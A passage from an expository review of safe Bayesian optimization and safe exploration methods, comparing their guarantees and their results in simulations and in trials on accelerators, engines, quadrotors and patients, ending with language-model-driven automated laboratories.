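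If L and E are correct, LoSBO never makes an unsafe query, with certainty rather than just high probability. The value of β then affects only how the learner explores, so users can change it freely, even in the middle of a run. A wrong kernel or length scale can't cause a violation either.

In the simulations, LoSBO with β = 2 outperformed SafeOpt with the correct norm and almost never failed to start. Fiedler and colleagues think it explored better because β = 2 makes the bands too narrow, which is dangerous in SafeOpt but harmless in LoSBO. LoSBO also outperformed SafeOpt when they set the length scale four times too long or five times too short. SafeOpt made unsafe queries when the length scale was too long, even with a proven β.

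The setup of these tests guaranteed LoSBO's perfect safety record. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, which no laboratory could do, and limited the noise. They also set E to twice the true noise limit to prevent false alarms, in which a safe setting gives a reading below the threshold and the operators shut down the plant. The simulations therefore provide evidence about LoSBO's performance, but not about whether engineers can supply a correct L.

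They may be able to derive one from physics or from a detailed simulation of the plant, as Fiedler and colleagues suggest. Estimating L during the run is riskier. Without noise, the steepest slope between any two measurements can't exceed the true steepest slope, so the estimate tends to be too low. The learner would also have to choose safe queries before it had an estimate to certify them with.

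Noise can also exceed the assumed limit, E. If a pressure gauge has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, no finite E covers them all. With E = 0.4 bar, about one reading in 32,000 would be too high by more than E, and LoSBO might then certify an unsafe temperature. The guarantee is therefore no longer absolute, though this risk may be acceptable.

LoSBO also lacks a proof that it finds the best reachable setting. SafeOpt's proof doesn't apply to LoSBO because it relies on the Gaussian process to expand the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, although they saw no such case.

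Both algorithms choose from a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three dials. LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO, avoids the grid by searching directly inside the certified region around each measurement. With one dial, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but still better than SafeOpt with a proven β. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on standard test functions with two and six dials and on a simple ten-dial peak, with 100 runs of 100 queries each.

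### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) keep the norm in *PACSBO* but try to learn it during the run. They object that engineers usually don't know the Lipschitz constant or the noise limit either. Their algorithm starts from the norm of the Gaussian process's mean curve, which is easy to calculate. In their tests, this norm approached the true one from below as measurements accumulated, so using it directly would be too optimistic.

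PACSBO generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements and calculates their norms. A neural network produces an estimate of the true norm, and PACSBO accepts it if it exceeds the average norm of the random functions by a margin for sampling error. If the estimate keeps failing this test, PACSBO multiplies it by a user-chosen safety factor. In examples where the true norm was 1, the estimate had to reach 5.71 with 5 measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. PACSBO is thus very cautious at first and becomes less so as it collects data.

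Tokmak and colleagues compared PACSBO with SafeOpt on functions with a norm of 2. SafeOpt explored more slowly than PACSBO when they set its assumed norm to 10, and it made unsafe queries when they set it to 0.4. PACSBO avoided unsafe queries in the latter test, even though its random functions were also much too smooth. A few example runs like these show how the method works but give little evidence of how often it fails.

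The theorem behind PACSBO assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Tokmak and colleagues point out that this can be false, especially if the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. The theorem also covers only the norm estimate, and they left proving that the whole algorithm is safe to later work.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) gave that proof in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* and also changed the norm estimate. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, discards those with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as its estimate. With their settings it can discard just under 80, so the estimate lies at about the 92nd percentile. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around each measurement, because a function can be smooth near the seed set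 and very steep elsewhere.

The estimate was too low for two of 200 random test functions with norms between 1 and 10. The theorem allows this for up to 10% of functions at the chosen settings. But Tokmak and colleagues generated the test functions in much the same way as the algorithm generates its own random functions. The theorem assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the algorithm's random functions, and the test was set up so that this was nearly true.

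Their six simulated robots are a harder test because the reward functions were not built from kernels. They trained a controller for each robot and then changed the physics, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander or lengthening a pole that a cart had to balance. The learner had to adjust the controller through one to eight parameters. It improved the performance of all six robots without violating the safety limit. SafeOpt often violated the limit when given a low guess for the norm, for example by crashing the lander. With a high guess, it mostly explored very little or stopped early.

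Part of that advantage comes from the new algorithm's ability to use a much finer grid inside its small regions. On the robots with six and eight dials, SafeOpt's grid was so coarse that it made almost no progress, even with a low norm. Tokmak and colleagues compared the new algorithm with SafeOpt using guessed norms, so the results show how a bad guess hurts SafeOpt but not how the new algorithm compares with a SafeOpt that has the correct norm.

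The guarantee is weaker than the one Fiedler and colleagues tested. At the paper's settings, the probability that all queries in a run are safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, and this bound holds only with 99% confidence. A permitted failure rate of 11% per run would be far too high for a vessel that could burst. A stricter setting would allow the algorithm to discard fewer of the largest norms, making it more cautious.

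Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption imposes a prior on the true function. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because measurements alone can't rule out a narrow spike with a very large norm between two settings. The data can lower the estimate only because the algorithm's random functions make such spikes improbable.

### Coverage on proteins and in active learning

The weighted conformal methods don't need the norm, but their proof of coverage doesn't apply to the shortcut that makes them practical. This shortcut uses the choice probabilities from only the last d steps. Prinster and colleagues tested it in simulations.

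The first tests used a library of fluorescent proteins in which an earlier study had measured every combination of a set of mutations. The learner could therefore simulate any experiment by looking up the measured result, and the software added some noise to it. The two design tasks were for blue and red fluorescence. The learner began with randomly chosen proteins and then favoured those with a high predicted fitness. In the first set of runs it was 55 times as likely to choose a protein with a predicted fitness of 1.0 as one with 0.5.

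Prinster and colleagues compared their method with standard conformal prediction and with the one-round correction of Fannjiang and colleagues. They repeated each test with hundreds of random seeds, which varied the initial proteins and later choices.

| Test | Model | Seeds | Steps | Depth d that kept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design, full conformal | ridge regression, 32 initial proteins | 1,000 | 5 | 2 |
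| Protein design, split conformal | neural network, 32 proteins each for training and calibration | 500 | 10 | 3 and 4 |
| Active learning, split conformal | Gaussian process | 350 | 70 | 3 |

In all three tests, the multistep method kept its average coverage at or above the target, while the other methods fell below it. In the ridge regression test, the one-round correction met the target at the first step, as its theorem predicts, fell below it at steps two to four, and met it again at step five. The multistep method's intervals were wider than the one-round correction's at steps two to four, where the extra width was needed to keep coverage, and about as wide at the other steps.

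Looking further back helped less and less. In the neural network test, the results for d = 3 and d = 4 almost overlapped. This is encouraging for a shortcut that has no proof, but the test ran for only ten steps, too few to show whether the ignored probabilities would matter in a longer run.

The active learning tests were longer, with 70 queries on each of four data sets, including the NASA airfoil measurements and data on medical expenses. The learner favoured queries where its Gaussian process was most uncertain, and a coin flip assigned each result to training or calibration. With d = 3, the method kept its coverage throughout on all four data sets, and its intervals narrowed as data accumulated.

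Adaptive conformal inference, another method in this test, also lost coverage. This doesn't contradict its theorem, which guarantees little over so short a run, but a laboratory that plans only 70 experiments would still see the loss of coverage.

With 350 seeds and a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage at each step would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the tests can detect a large loss of coverage but not a loss of one point. The tests also average over seeds, as the theorem averages over starting data, so they don't show how coverage differs between lucky and unlucky starting data.

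A more serious problem is that some intervals were infinitely wide. An infinite interval always contains the true value, so it counts as a success. If a quarter of the intervals are infinite, the rest need to cover only 87% of outcomes for the total to reach 90%. In the neural network test, both the multistep method and the one-round correction sometimes gave infinite intervals. Prinster and colleagues concluded that the learner had chosen its proteins too aggressively for the intervals to be reliably informative.

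They then repeated the active learning tests with a cap on the learner's preference for any single query. With the cap, all intervals were finite on all four data sets, and coverage stayed on target for all 70 steps. The model's error fell more slowly at first on some data sets, but by the end it was similar with and without the cap on most of them. A slower start may be worth accepting for usable intervals if a laboratory can run 70 experiments, but the delay would matter more if it could run only ten.

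### Tests of policy control

The simulations in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) measure the harm from experiments directly, whereas coverage tests count wrong predictions. They include active learning on three data sets with a risk tolerance of α = 0.2, and the design of biological sequences, some of which are infeasible.

A tolerance of α = 0.2 is easy to meet, because four calibration queries without a violation are enough. Tests at this tolerance are relevant to failed syntheses and wasted assays, but they can't show how the method would perform with rare and serious accidents.

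In sequence design, more than 80% of the optimizer's proposals became infeasible when nothing controlled its policy. The optimizer kept moving towards sequences with high predicted scores, whether or not they would work. Control is clearly useful here even if nobody is in danger, because without it a laboratory would waste most of its experiments.

More surprisingly, a moderate amount of control sometimes led to better final results than no control, probably because infeasible sequences use up the budget. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 sequences and learns nothing from the infeasible ones. Without control it gets 20 useful results, and with a tolerance of 0.2 it gets 80. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 80 is on average about 0.56 standard deviations higher than the best of 20. Control then gives a better final result unless the feasible sequences chosen without control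 score, on average, more than 0.56 standard deviations higher than those chosen with it.

Very strict control would lose this advantage. Cutting the infeasible share from 20% to 1% would add only 19 useful results and so raise the expected best score by less than 0.1 standard deviations, but the learner would have to stay much closer to the safe policy. This is why moderate control can beat both extremes. Control can also help by keeping the optimizer near data where its predictions are accurate.

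The benefit depends on the task. Control may only slow the search if infeasible sequences still provide useful measurements, or if the safe policy rarely produces the best sequences. A laboratory also does not know beforehand which tolerance will turn out to be moderate. If it tried several and reported the best, part of the improvement would be due to chance.

### Different failures, different counts

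The methods cannot be ranked by their failure rates (zero for LoSBO, about 4% for SafeOpt with β = 2, and a tolerance of 20% for policy control) because these figures refer to different events.

| Test | What counts as a failure | How the test counts it |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt and LoSBO | at least one unsafe query | share of whole runs, for each function |
| Norm estimation | an estimate below the true norm | share of functions |
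| Conformal intervals | an outcome outside its interval | share of seeds at each step |
| Policy control | the loss caused by a query | average per query |

Suppose a policy controller meets its 20% tolerance exactly and violations are independent. A run of 20 queries then has a 99% chance of at least one violation, so the controller would fail almost every run by SafeOpt's standard. Conversely, if each failed SafeOpt run contained a single unsafe query, the 3.95% failure rate would mean that only 0.2% of queries were unsafe on average. SafeOpt with β = 2 would then easily meet the controller's 20% tolerance, even on its worst function, where 1.4% of queries would be unsafe.

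Conformal coverage measures how often prediction intervals contain the actual outcome, so it isn't comparable to measures of safety. An interval can miss because a batch's yield was higher than expected, which harms nobody. An interval that correctly predicts that the pressure will exceed the limit counts as a success, even if the laboratory runs the batch and the vessel bursts.

The learners also had different information. SafeOpt and LoSBO received a Lipschitz constant taken from the true function, which a laboratory would have to find in some other way. LoSBO's zero therefore depends on knowledge that a laboratory may not have. The conformal methods received the probability with which the software chose each query, which a laboratory's own software can record.

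## Trials on accelerators, engines, robots and patients

Trials on real machines and patients test conditions that simulations often leave out. For example, equipment may react badly to sudden changes, and engineers must pick a length scale without knowing the right one. Unlike simulations, these trials have no known function against which to check the learner's confidence bands.

The most informative trials took place on a proton accelerator and an X-ray laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) compared safe Bayesian optimizers with standard ones that ignore safety, and reported a failure of one of their own safe methods.

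### The machines and their limits

The proton accelerator delivers a beam with an average power of 1.3 megawatts. Protons that stray from the beam can damage the surrounding equipment and make it radioactive. To prevent this, a protection system shuts off the beam if any critical signal passes its limit. Restarting the machine after such a shutdown, called an interlock, takes time.

The learner adjusted magnets that shape the beam near its source, each over a range of 4 amperes, and started from a single setting at which the machine already ran. It tried to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals while respecting 224 limits, mostly on currents, temperatures and beam losses. Each limit became a constraint function, (signal − limit)/limit, which is −1 when the signal is zero and reaches 0 at the limit. Some signals have a warning level below the level that triggers an interlock, which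 shuts off the beam. For those, the learner used the warning level as its limit, so it could violate a constraint without triggering an interlock.

The X-ray laser accelerates electrons and sends them through rows of permanent magnets, where they emit short X-ray pulses. Stray electrons can slowly demagnetize those magnets. The learner adjusted target positions for the electron beam (10 according to the main text, 24 according to a figure caption) to maximize pulse energy. It combined the readings of 16 loss monitors into one limit.

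### Searching along a line

SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of settings. With 16 magnets and only ten positions for each, the list would have 10¹⁶ entries. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues avoid this in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) by running SafeOpt on one line of settings at a time. Each line passes through the best setting found so far. They used this method to tune up to 40 parameters of the X-ray laser at once.

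Lines are easy to search, but most of them miss the best setting. For randomly chosen lines, the proven bound on the remaining error shrinks roughly as K^(−2/(d − 1)), where K is the number of lines and d is the number of independent directions that affect the result. Halving the bound takes 4 times as many lines when d = 5 and about 180 times as many when d = 16. The search progresses much faster near a local optimum, so in practice the method mostly improves settings that are already decent.

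The 2022 version chooses its lines from data instead of at random. Each round starts with two measurements per magnet, at settings in a small ball around the current best one. The method then uses the model to pick the best safe setting in the ball, and takes ten more measurements along the line from the old best setting through the new one. A round therefore takes 20 measurements for 5 magnets and 42 for 16.

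Within the ball or along the line, the learner usually runs the safe setting that looks best under an optimistic estimate. If a setting not certified as safe looks better, the learner may run the safe setting closest to it to find out whether the safe set extends that far. Like GoOSE, it tests near the boundary mainly where a good result may lie beyond it.

### Step limits and safety margins

Kirschner and colleagues also limited the size of each step. Every query had to lie within 0.1 of the current best setting, on a scale where each magnet's range has length 1. The learner could therefore change one magnet by up to 0.4 amperes, or all 16 by up to 0.1 amperes each. The feedback systems that keep the beam stable may not be able to follow an abrupt change. They also need time to settle after each step, and an optimizer without the step limit took about 1.5 times as long to finish. A step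 limit can trap the search at a local optimum, but they saw no loss of performance from it.

As a second precaution, the learner kept a safety margin, certifying a setting only if the upper confidence bound on every signal was at least 10% below the limit. The margin is needed because the model predicts a signal's average, but the protection system reacts to individual readings. If the average is exactly at the limit, about half of all readings exceed it. If the average is 10% below the limit and the readings have a standard deviation of 5% of the limit, only 2.3% exceed it.

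These precautions mattered because the confidence bands were narrow. Kirschner and colleagues set β = 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model would leave a 16% chance that a signal's true average lies above its upper bound. SafeOpt's theorem requires a much larger β. Safety on the accelerator therefore depended on a combination of engineering choices that no theorem covers, including scaling the data so that the model treats any setting far from a measurement as unsafe.

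### What happened on the accelerators

The comparison included two common optimizers, CMA-ES and Nelder–Mead, neither of which accounts for limits during the search. CMA-ES draws random settings around a central one and gradually shifts and reshapes the region it draws from towards the better results. Nelder–Mead keeps a small group of settings and repeatedly replaces the worst one.

The first proton trials ran at about a twentieth of the normal beam current, where losses are lower. The operators detuned five magnets to give the optimizers something to improve. The later trials ran at full current with 16 magnets and started from the normal operating setting.

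| Trial | Optimizer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low current, 5 magnets | safe line search | no violation reported |
| Low current, 5 magnets | line search without safety limits | interlock at step 19 |
| Low current, 5 magnets | CMA-ES | violation at step 12, no interlock |
| Low current, 5 magnets | Nelder–Mead | violations at steps 2–4, interlock at step 12 |
| Full current, 16 magnets | safe line search, direction from data | two runs, no interlock |
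| Full current, 16 magnets | safe line search, one magnet at a time | interlock, stopped after 110 steps |
| Full current, 16 magnets | CMA-ES | interlock, stopped after 50 steps |

Safety did not reduce performance. At low current, the safe methods and CMA-ES reached about the same final loss, and the line search with a step limit reached it fastest. At full current, the line search matched or beat both CMA-ES and the human operators.

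The most instructive result is that the safe search that changed one magnet at a time triggered an interlock. At full current, Kirschner and colleagues used an earlier configuration with no safety margin. To save computing time, it also replaced the 224 limits with a single limit on the highest of the 224 scaled signals. They suspect that this maximum was too irregular for the model, or that a signal was already close to its limit and noise pushed it over.

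The maximum of several signals can hide a danger that the separate signals would show. Suppose that increasing a magnet's current lowers one signal from 60% to 55% of its limit and raises another from 30% to 50%. The maximum falls from 60% to 55%, so the change looks safe, but after three more steps of the same size the second signal reaches 110%. Modelling each signal separately would have shown the rise from 30% to 50%.

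The two clean runs at full current also used this weaker configuration. The version with a margin, which Kirschner and colleagues recommend, produced its clean results at low current, where the machine was further from its limits. The 16-magnet trial did involve "16 parameters subject to 224 constraints", but the learner modelled those constraints as a single function.

None of the optimizers, including CMA-ES, caused any losses on the X-ray laser, so the trial could not show that the safe methods were safer. All the optimizers reached similar pulse energies, but without a step limit the energy often dropped sharply during the search. Small steps are therefore an advantage when scientists are using the beam at the same time.

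### When the length scale is too long

Kirschner and colleagues used an artificial function, rather than the accelerator, to show how a wrong length scale leads to an unsafe query. They fitted the function with length scales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 of a setting's range. With 0.5, the model wrongly classified part of the unsafe region as safe after its first measurement, and the learner then ran a query there.

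The effect can be calculated for the kernel, β and margin used on the accelerator. Suppose the first reading is noise-free and the signal is at 50% of its limit.

| Length scale | Distance certified after one reading |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% of the range |
| 0.2 | 6% of the range |
| 0.5 | 15% of the range |

If the signal climbs steadily from 50% to 100% of its limit over 12% of the range, only the longest length scale is unsafe for this step. The step limit would have prevented the violation, because a step of 10% of the range takes the signal only to 92% of its limit. It would not prevent a violation if the signal rose twice as fast.

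For the real machines, the researchers fixed the length scale at 0.2 and worked with the operators to choose each setting's allowed range, so that a change of less than 10% of the range would have only a moderate effect. They recommend plotting the predicted safe set for each setting after the first measurement, before the learner runs anything new. If the set includes a change known to be dangerous, the operator can shorten the length scale or narrow the range.

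During the run, the software plotted the measurements, confidence bands and predicted safe interval along each line. If the safe interval hardly grows, the length scale may be too short. If the fitted curve looks smoother than the measurements, or queries land close to the limit, the operators should make the model more cautious. Searching along lines makes this check possible, because nobody can inspect a function of 16 variables by eye.

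The check is limited because a graph shows only one line through the space of settings, and an operator can recognize only dangers they know from experience. Changing the length scale during a run also breaks the SafeOpt theorem's assumption that the kernel is fixed. If the model has already made a mistake, a violation may leave it with no certified setting within reach. In that case, Kirschner and colleagues advise going back to an earlier safe setting and restarting with a shorter length scale.

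### Fuel systems and safe ramps

In fuel-injection systems, the path between two settings can also be dangerous. Schillinger and colleagues, whose waypoint checks are described above, adapted safe active learning to an engine's high-pressure fuel supply and measured the system at fixed points. Zimmer and colleagues wanted to model how the pressure changes over time, so their learner had to keep the system moving.

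Their learner controlled the engine speed and the signal to the fuel pump. A rail pressure above 18 megapascals could damage the system. Pressure depends on recent inputs as well as current ones, so the model used seven present and past values of the two inputs. The seed set was 25 short trajectories around a point that an expert had chosen as safe. The learner then planned 250 five-point ramps and ran them one after another. If the pressure passed the limit, the system interrupted the ramp and the researchers counted it as unsafe.

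The learner accepts a ramp only if the probability that all its points are safe exceeds 1 − α. Checking each point separately would not be enough, because five points with a 1% risk each can give the whole ramp a risk of almost 5%, depending on how strongly the points are correlated. Far from any data, the safety model has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so a single point has only a 2.3% chance of being safe.

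The trial did not test a strict guarantee. To limit the risk over 250 ramps to 5%, the theorem of Zimmer and colleagues requires α = 0.0002. Their corrected paper reports the main comparison for α = 0.5 and 0.8, and even 0.5 allows ramps that are almost as likely to be unsafe as safe. They compared their learner with one that picked ramps at random under the same safety rule, and repeated each test five times. A graph shows how the share of unsafe ramps varied with α, but the text does not give the rates.

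In a separate simulation without any safety rule, more than 40% of the trajectories were unsafe on average, both for the researchers' own learner and for an older method that chose ramps by a different measure of information. This gives some idea of what the rule prevents, but the comparison was not run on the real fuel system.

### Checking a ramp quickly

The learner has to check many candidate ramps while an expensive test bench stands idle. No formula gives the probability that a whole ramp is safe, so the usual method samples thousands of pressure curves from the Gaussian process and counts how many cross the limit. This is slow when the tolerated risk is small, because estimating a risk of 0.001 to within about 10% takes around 100,000 curves.

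Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, replace most of this counting with an inequality. They rescale the pressure curve so that its predicted course is 0 and the limit is 1. Let m be the median of the highest point that a simulated curve reaches, and let σ be the largest standard deviation along the ramp. The probability that the ramp is unsafe is then at most

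1 − Φ((1 − m)/σ).

With m = 0.3 and σ = 0.2, the bound is 0.0002. A few hundred curves are enough to estimate a median fairly well. If the true median were 0.33, the bound would still be only 0.0004. The software starts with 100 curves and doubles the number until it can decide. It also counts crossings directly, because the inequality can make a safe ramp look unsafe.

In simulated tests based on the same fuel system, the combined method completed 134 rounds at a tolerance of 0.001, while plain counting completed about 12 in the same computing time. Part of this gap arises because plain counting used far more curves than most decisions need, about 3.3 million for every check by the sample-size rule that Tebbe and colleagues give.

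The speed is impressive, but the violations are more worrying. The true pressure was available in the simulation, so Tebbe and colleagues could count the unsafe points the learner collected. The counts are averages over ten runs of the combined method.

| Tolerance α | Rounds | Unsafe points | Unsafe points per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73 | 9.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 136 | 15.0 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 134 | 10.8 | 8 |

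Making the tolerance 100 times stricter reduced the rate of unsafe points by only about a third. Plain counting had almost the same problem, with 1.2 unsafe points in 12.5 rounds at the strictest tolerance, so the faster check is unlikely to be the cause. More probably, the Gaussian process gave wrong probabilities for this system, and calculating the risk from them more accurately would not help much. On a smooth test function, the combined method collected only 0.3 unsafe points in 65 rounds at the same tolerance.

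### Quadrotors

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four rotors, and badly chosen controller settings can make it unstable. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause applied SafeOpt to this problem in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2016). The seed set was an initial controller that flew safely but performed poorly. The learner tried new settings in flight, but only those whose predicted performance stayed above a threshold. It found better settings without human intervention. According to Stenger and colleagues, the trial used a constant β of 2, a kernel with short length scales and fixed model parameters.

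Here a single performance score also served as the measure of safety. This is convenient, but a low average error can include a brief, dangerous one. If a quadrotor follows its path perfectly for nine seconds and is half a metre off for one, its average error is 5 cm. The later version of SafeOpt has separate safety functions, so engineers can also limit the largest error.

Stenger and colleagues list later trials of safe optimization on rotating drives, pendulums and legged robots. A team including Menn, who co-developed LoSBO, applied a safe algorithm based on a Lipschitz constant to a car's steering controller. Some algorithms handle changing conditions. One calculates a separate safe set for each operating condition. Another adapts a quadrotor's controller when its dynamics change over time, a case that SafeOpt's original theorem does not cover.

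Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 trial in which Wischnewski and colleagues, who work on autonomous racing, reported safety violations and traced them to wrong model parameters. Many later teams have kept these parameters fixed during the run so that a few misleading measurements can't lengthen the length scale. But Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose the fixed values for an unknown function.

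### Stimulating one patient's spinal cord

The clinical trial of StageOpt involved one patient, who had lost the use of their arms and legs. Sui and colleagues stimulated the spinal cord through a 32-electrode implant to help the patient grip. Bad stimulation patterns are often painful and can set back rehabilitation. The safety rule required every pattern to stay above a threshold.

Over ten weeks, the patient completed 564 trials, each with a fixed stimulation pattern. StageOpt chose which electrodes to use, using comparisons between patterns instead of numerical scores. The researchers tested the frequency and strength of the stimulation by exhaustive search within a narrow range, which kept the learner away from extreme stimulation.

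StageOpt did not try any unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. After about 400 iterations, its patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen.

The comparison with the physicians is weaker than it looks because the patient practised gripping for ten weeks. Sui and colleagues assume that the patient's response to stimulation stays the same, and they acknowledge that this ignores any recovery. If practice alone improved the grip by 20%, a pattern tested in week ten would beat an equally good one tested in week one. The graph of results shows the physicians' best choice as a fixed level. Alternating that choice with StageOpt's best pattern in the final weeks, without telling the patient which was which, would have separated the effect of the pattern from that of practice.

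Even a perfect comparison would concern only one person. Injuries and the positions of implanted electrodes vary between patients, so a stimulation pattern that is comfortable for one may hurt another. The trial shows that a safe learner can work in a clinic for weeks, but not how often the method would hurt patients in general.

### Dose-finding with toxicity limits

In drug trials, "safe" has a different meaning. Some patients will have toxic reactions at almost any useful dose, so the limit applies to the proportion who do. In an early-phase trial, investigators choose each new patient's dose based on the results so far. Shen, Wang and colleagues developed a method for such trials in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020), which tries to give as many patients as possible an effective dose while keeping toxicity within the limit with high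 probability.

In numerical experiments on synthetic and real-world data, their method found the best dose more often, and with fewer patients, than established trial designs. No patient received a dose that the algorithm chose. Losalka and Scarlett's drug-trial example, described earlier, is also hypothetical and illustrates a theorem.

In a simulated trial the programmer chooses the toxicity curve, but in a real one investigators have to estimate it, usually from a single yes-or-no toxicity result per patient. Suppose the limit on the toxicity rate is 30% and two of the first ten patients at some dose have a toxic reaction. The observed rate is 20%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 51%. The investigators would need many more patients at that dose to show from its results alone that it meets the limit. Dose-finding methods therefore combine results from several doses by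 assuming a form for the toxicity curve, and their safety depends on that assumption.

The stimulation trial and dose-finding trials provide different kinds of evidence, and neither can replace the other. Researchers could learn one person's limits in detail from the hundreds of results in the stimulation trial, whereas a dose-finding trial collects a few results from each of many people and provides information about an average.

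### What engineers do now

Most engineers who use Bayesian optimization on real machines do not use a safe version. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware papers from up to 2025, and 57 of them used the basic method with no special treatment of safety, changing conditions or multiple aims. Safe exploration is among the most popular extensions, but much of the work with advanced methods uses laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small quadrotors. The vast majority of the trials tuned fewer than ten settings, so tuning 16 magnets, as at the Paul Scherrer Institute, is unusual.

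The same review lists recent industrial work on metal 3D printing, electric motors and machines for the semiconductor industry. Without a safe set, engineers can restrict the allowed ranges until no combination is dangerous, stop an experiment when it starts to go wrong, or give failed experiments a fixed penalty so that the optimizer avoids similar settings. A penalty applies only after an experiment has failed, so it is better suited to minor failures, such as a robot stumbling, than to serious ones, such as a burst pipe.

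Current research in process engineering gives the learner more prior knowledge. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) assume that engineers already have a rough linear model of a plant and a controller that stabilizes it. A Gaussian process learns only the difference between that model and the real plant. At every moment, the software picks an input close to the one the stabilizing controller would use. The input must reduce a measure of the plant's distance from its target, even if the Gaussian process is wrong by the full width of its confidence band.

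This is a sensible design for a chemical plant, which usually has a working controller before anyone adds a learner. However, the results come from simulations of a simple two-variable system and a plant with three water tanks. The guarantee also doesn't apply when no available input satisfies the safety condition, because the controller may then relax that condition, with a penalty.

Tonini and colleagues also tested the confidence bands. On the simple system, intervals that should have covered 95% of outcomes covered only about 34% with a common type of kernel, although the average predictions were good. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard deviations were too small by a factor of about 4.5. With another standard kernel, the intervals covered 74.5% of outcomes, but the predictions were less accurate.

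The remedy is to widen the bands until they cover 95% of a separate set of measurements. This is much better than trusting the original bands, and any laboratory with spare data could do it. But the extra measurements come from conditions in which the plant has already operated, so they provide little evidence about the first step beyond those conditions.

### How many clean runs are enough

None of the physical trials comes close to measuring a small failure rate. If runs are independent and each has probability p of a violation, the chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Observing n such runs rules out a violation rate of p or more with 95% confidence only if this chance is at most 5%.

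| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a violation. If one violation occurs, the total rises to 473 runs. At an hour per run, 299 runs would occupy an accelerator for more than 12 days, and operators are unlikely to give up that much time just to measure safety.

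The best line search at the Paul Scherrer Institute completed two runs at full current without a violation. From those runs alone, its violation rate could be as high as 78% per run. The comparison with CMA-ES is just as uncertain. If the two optimizers were equally dangerous and exactly one of the three runs was going to fail, it would have been the single CMA-ES run one time in three. The low-current trials also favored the line search, which makes a real difference more plausible, but they don't show how large it is.

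Counting queries instead of runs makes the methods look safer. The spinal cord study had 564 trials without a violation, which would put the violation rate below 0.53% per trial if the trials were independent. But StageOpt chose each pattern for its similarity to patterns that had already proved safe, and the same patient judged them all, so the trials were not independent. The figure may be a fair estimate of the risk of another trial with that patient, but it doesn't apply to a new patient.

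The risk can differ greatly from one function to the next, as it did in the simulations of Fiedler and colleagues. Suppose a learner always fails on one machine in ten and never on the rest. Even 299 clean runs on a good machine would not reveal the problem. Researchers would need clean results from 29 different machines to show that the learner fails on fewer than 10% of them.

Experts also helped the learners a great deal by choosing the seed sets, the allowed ranges and often the length scales. This is good practice, but it means that the trials tested each learner together with its experts, and a laboratory without such experts should expect worse results. The count of violations should also include any that occur while engineers are still adjusting the model.

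Protection systems make such trials possible but also limit what can be learned from them. On the accelerator, an interlock prevented a mistake from causing possible damage, and the only loss was time. If the learner causes a dangerous condition in 1% of runs and the protection system fails to respond to one in 1,000 such conditions, damage occurs in one run in 100,000. This assumes that the two fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the learner may drive the machine into danger when the protection system can't detect it.

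Unpublished failures could distort the record even more. Suppose a method causes a violation in 30% of runs, and 100 teams each test it three times. About 34 teams will see no violation. If only those teams publish, readers will find 102 runs without a violation and could conclude that the violation rate is below 3%. Nobody knows how many trials of safe learning have gone unpublished. The reports by Kirschner and by Wischnewski and their colleagues are valuable partly because they include violations by learners that were meant to be safe. Teams could make the record more reliable by announcing their trials in advance and reporting every run, including those made while they were choosing the length scale.

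## Reports, surveys and safety tests from automated laboratories

In most trials on accelerators, engines and robots, the learner adjusted a fixed set of numerical settings on one machine. A self-driving laboratory may also choose the reagents, the instruments and the order of the steps, and in some of the newest laboratories a language model writes the program that moves the robots. Mistakes can start in the plan, the code, the equipment or the analysis, and many never cause a signal to cross a limit.

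### What the laboratories do

Many self-driving laboratories still work on one narrow kind of problem. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, makes inorganic powders. Software plans the recipes, robots carry them out, and more software identifies the product. The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) describes a wider ambition for such laboratories, which would also refine hypotheses and help research groups work together.

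Language models have widened the range of tasks that automated laboratories can do. Coscientist, an early system described in *AutoLabs*, used GPT-4 to break a synthesis goal into steps, look up the hardware's documentation and send commands to liquid-handling robots. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's goal into instructions for a robotic workstation called Big Kahuna. It checks and corrects its own plans, but Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that it still needs an expert in the loop.

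*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated cloud laboratory. The model designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells. In two months the laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them and cut the protein's cost by about 40% from an earlier benchmark, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

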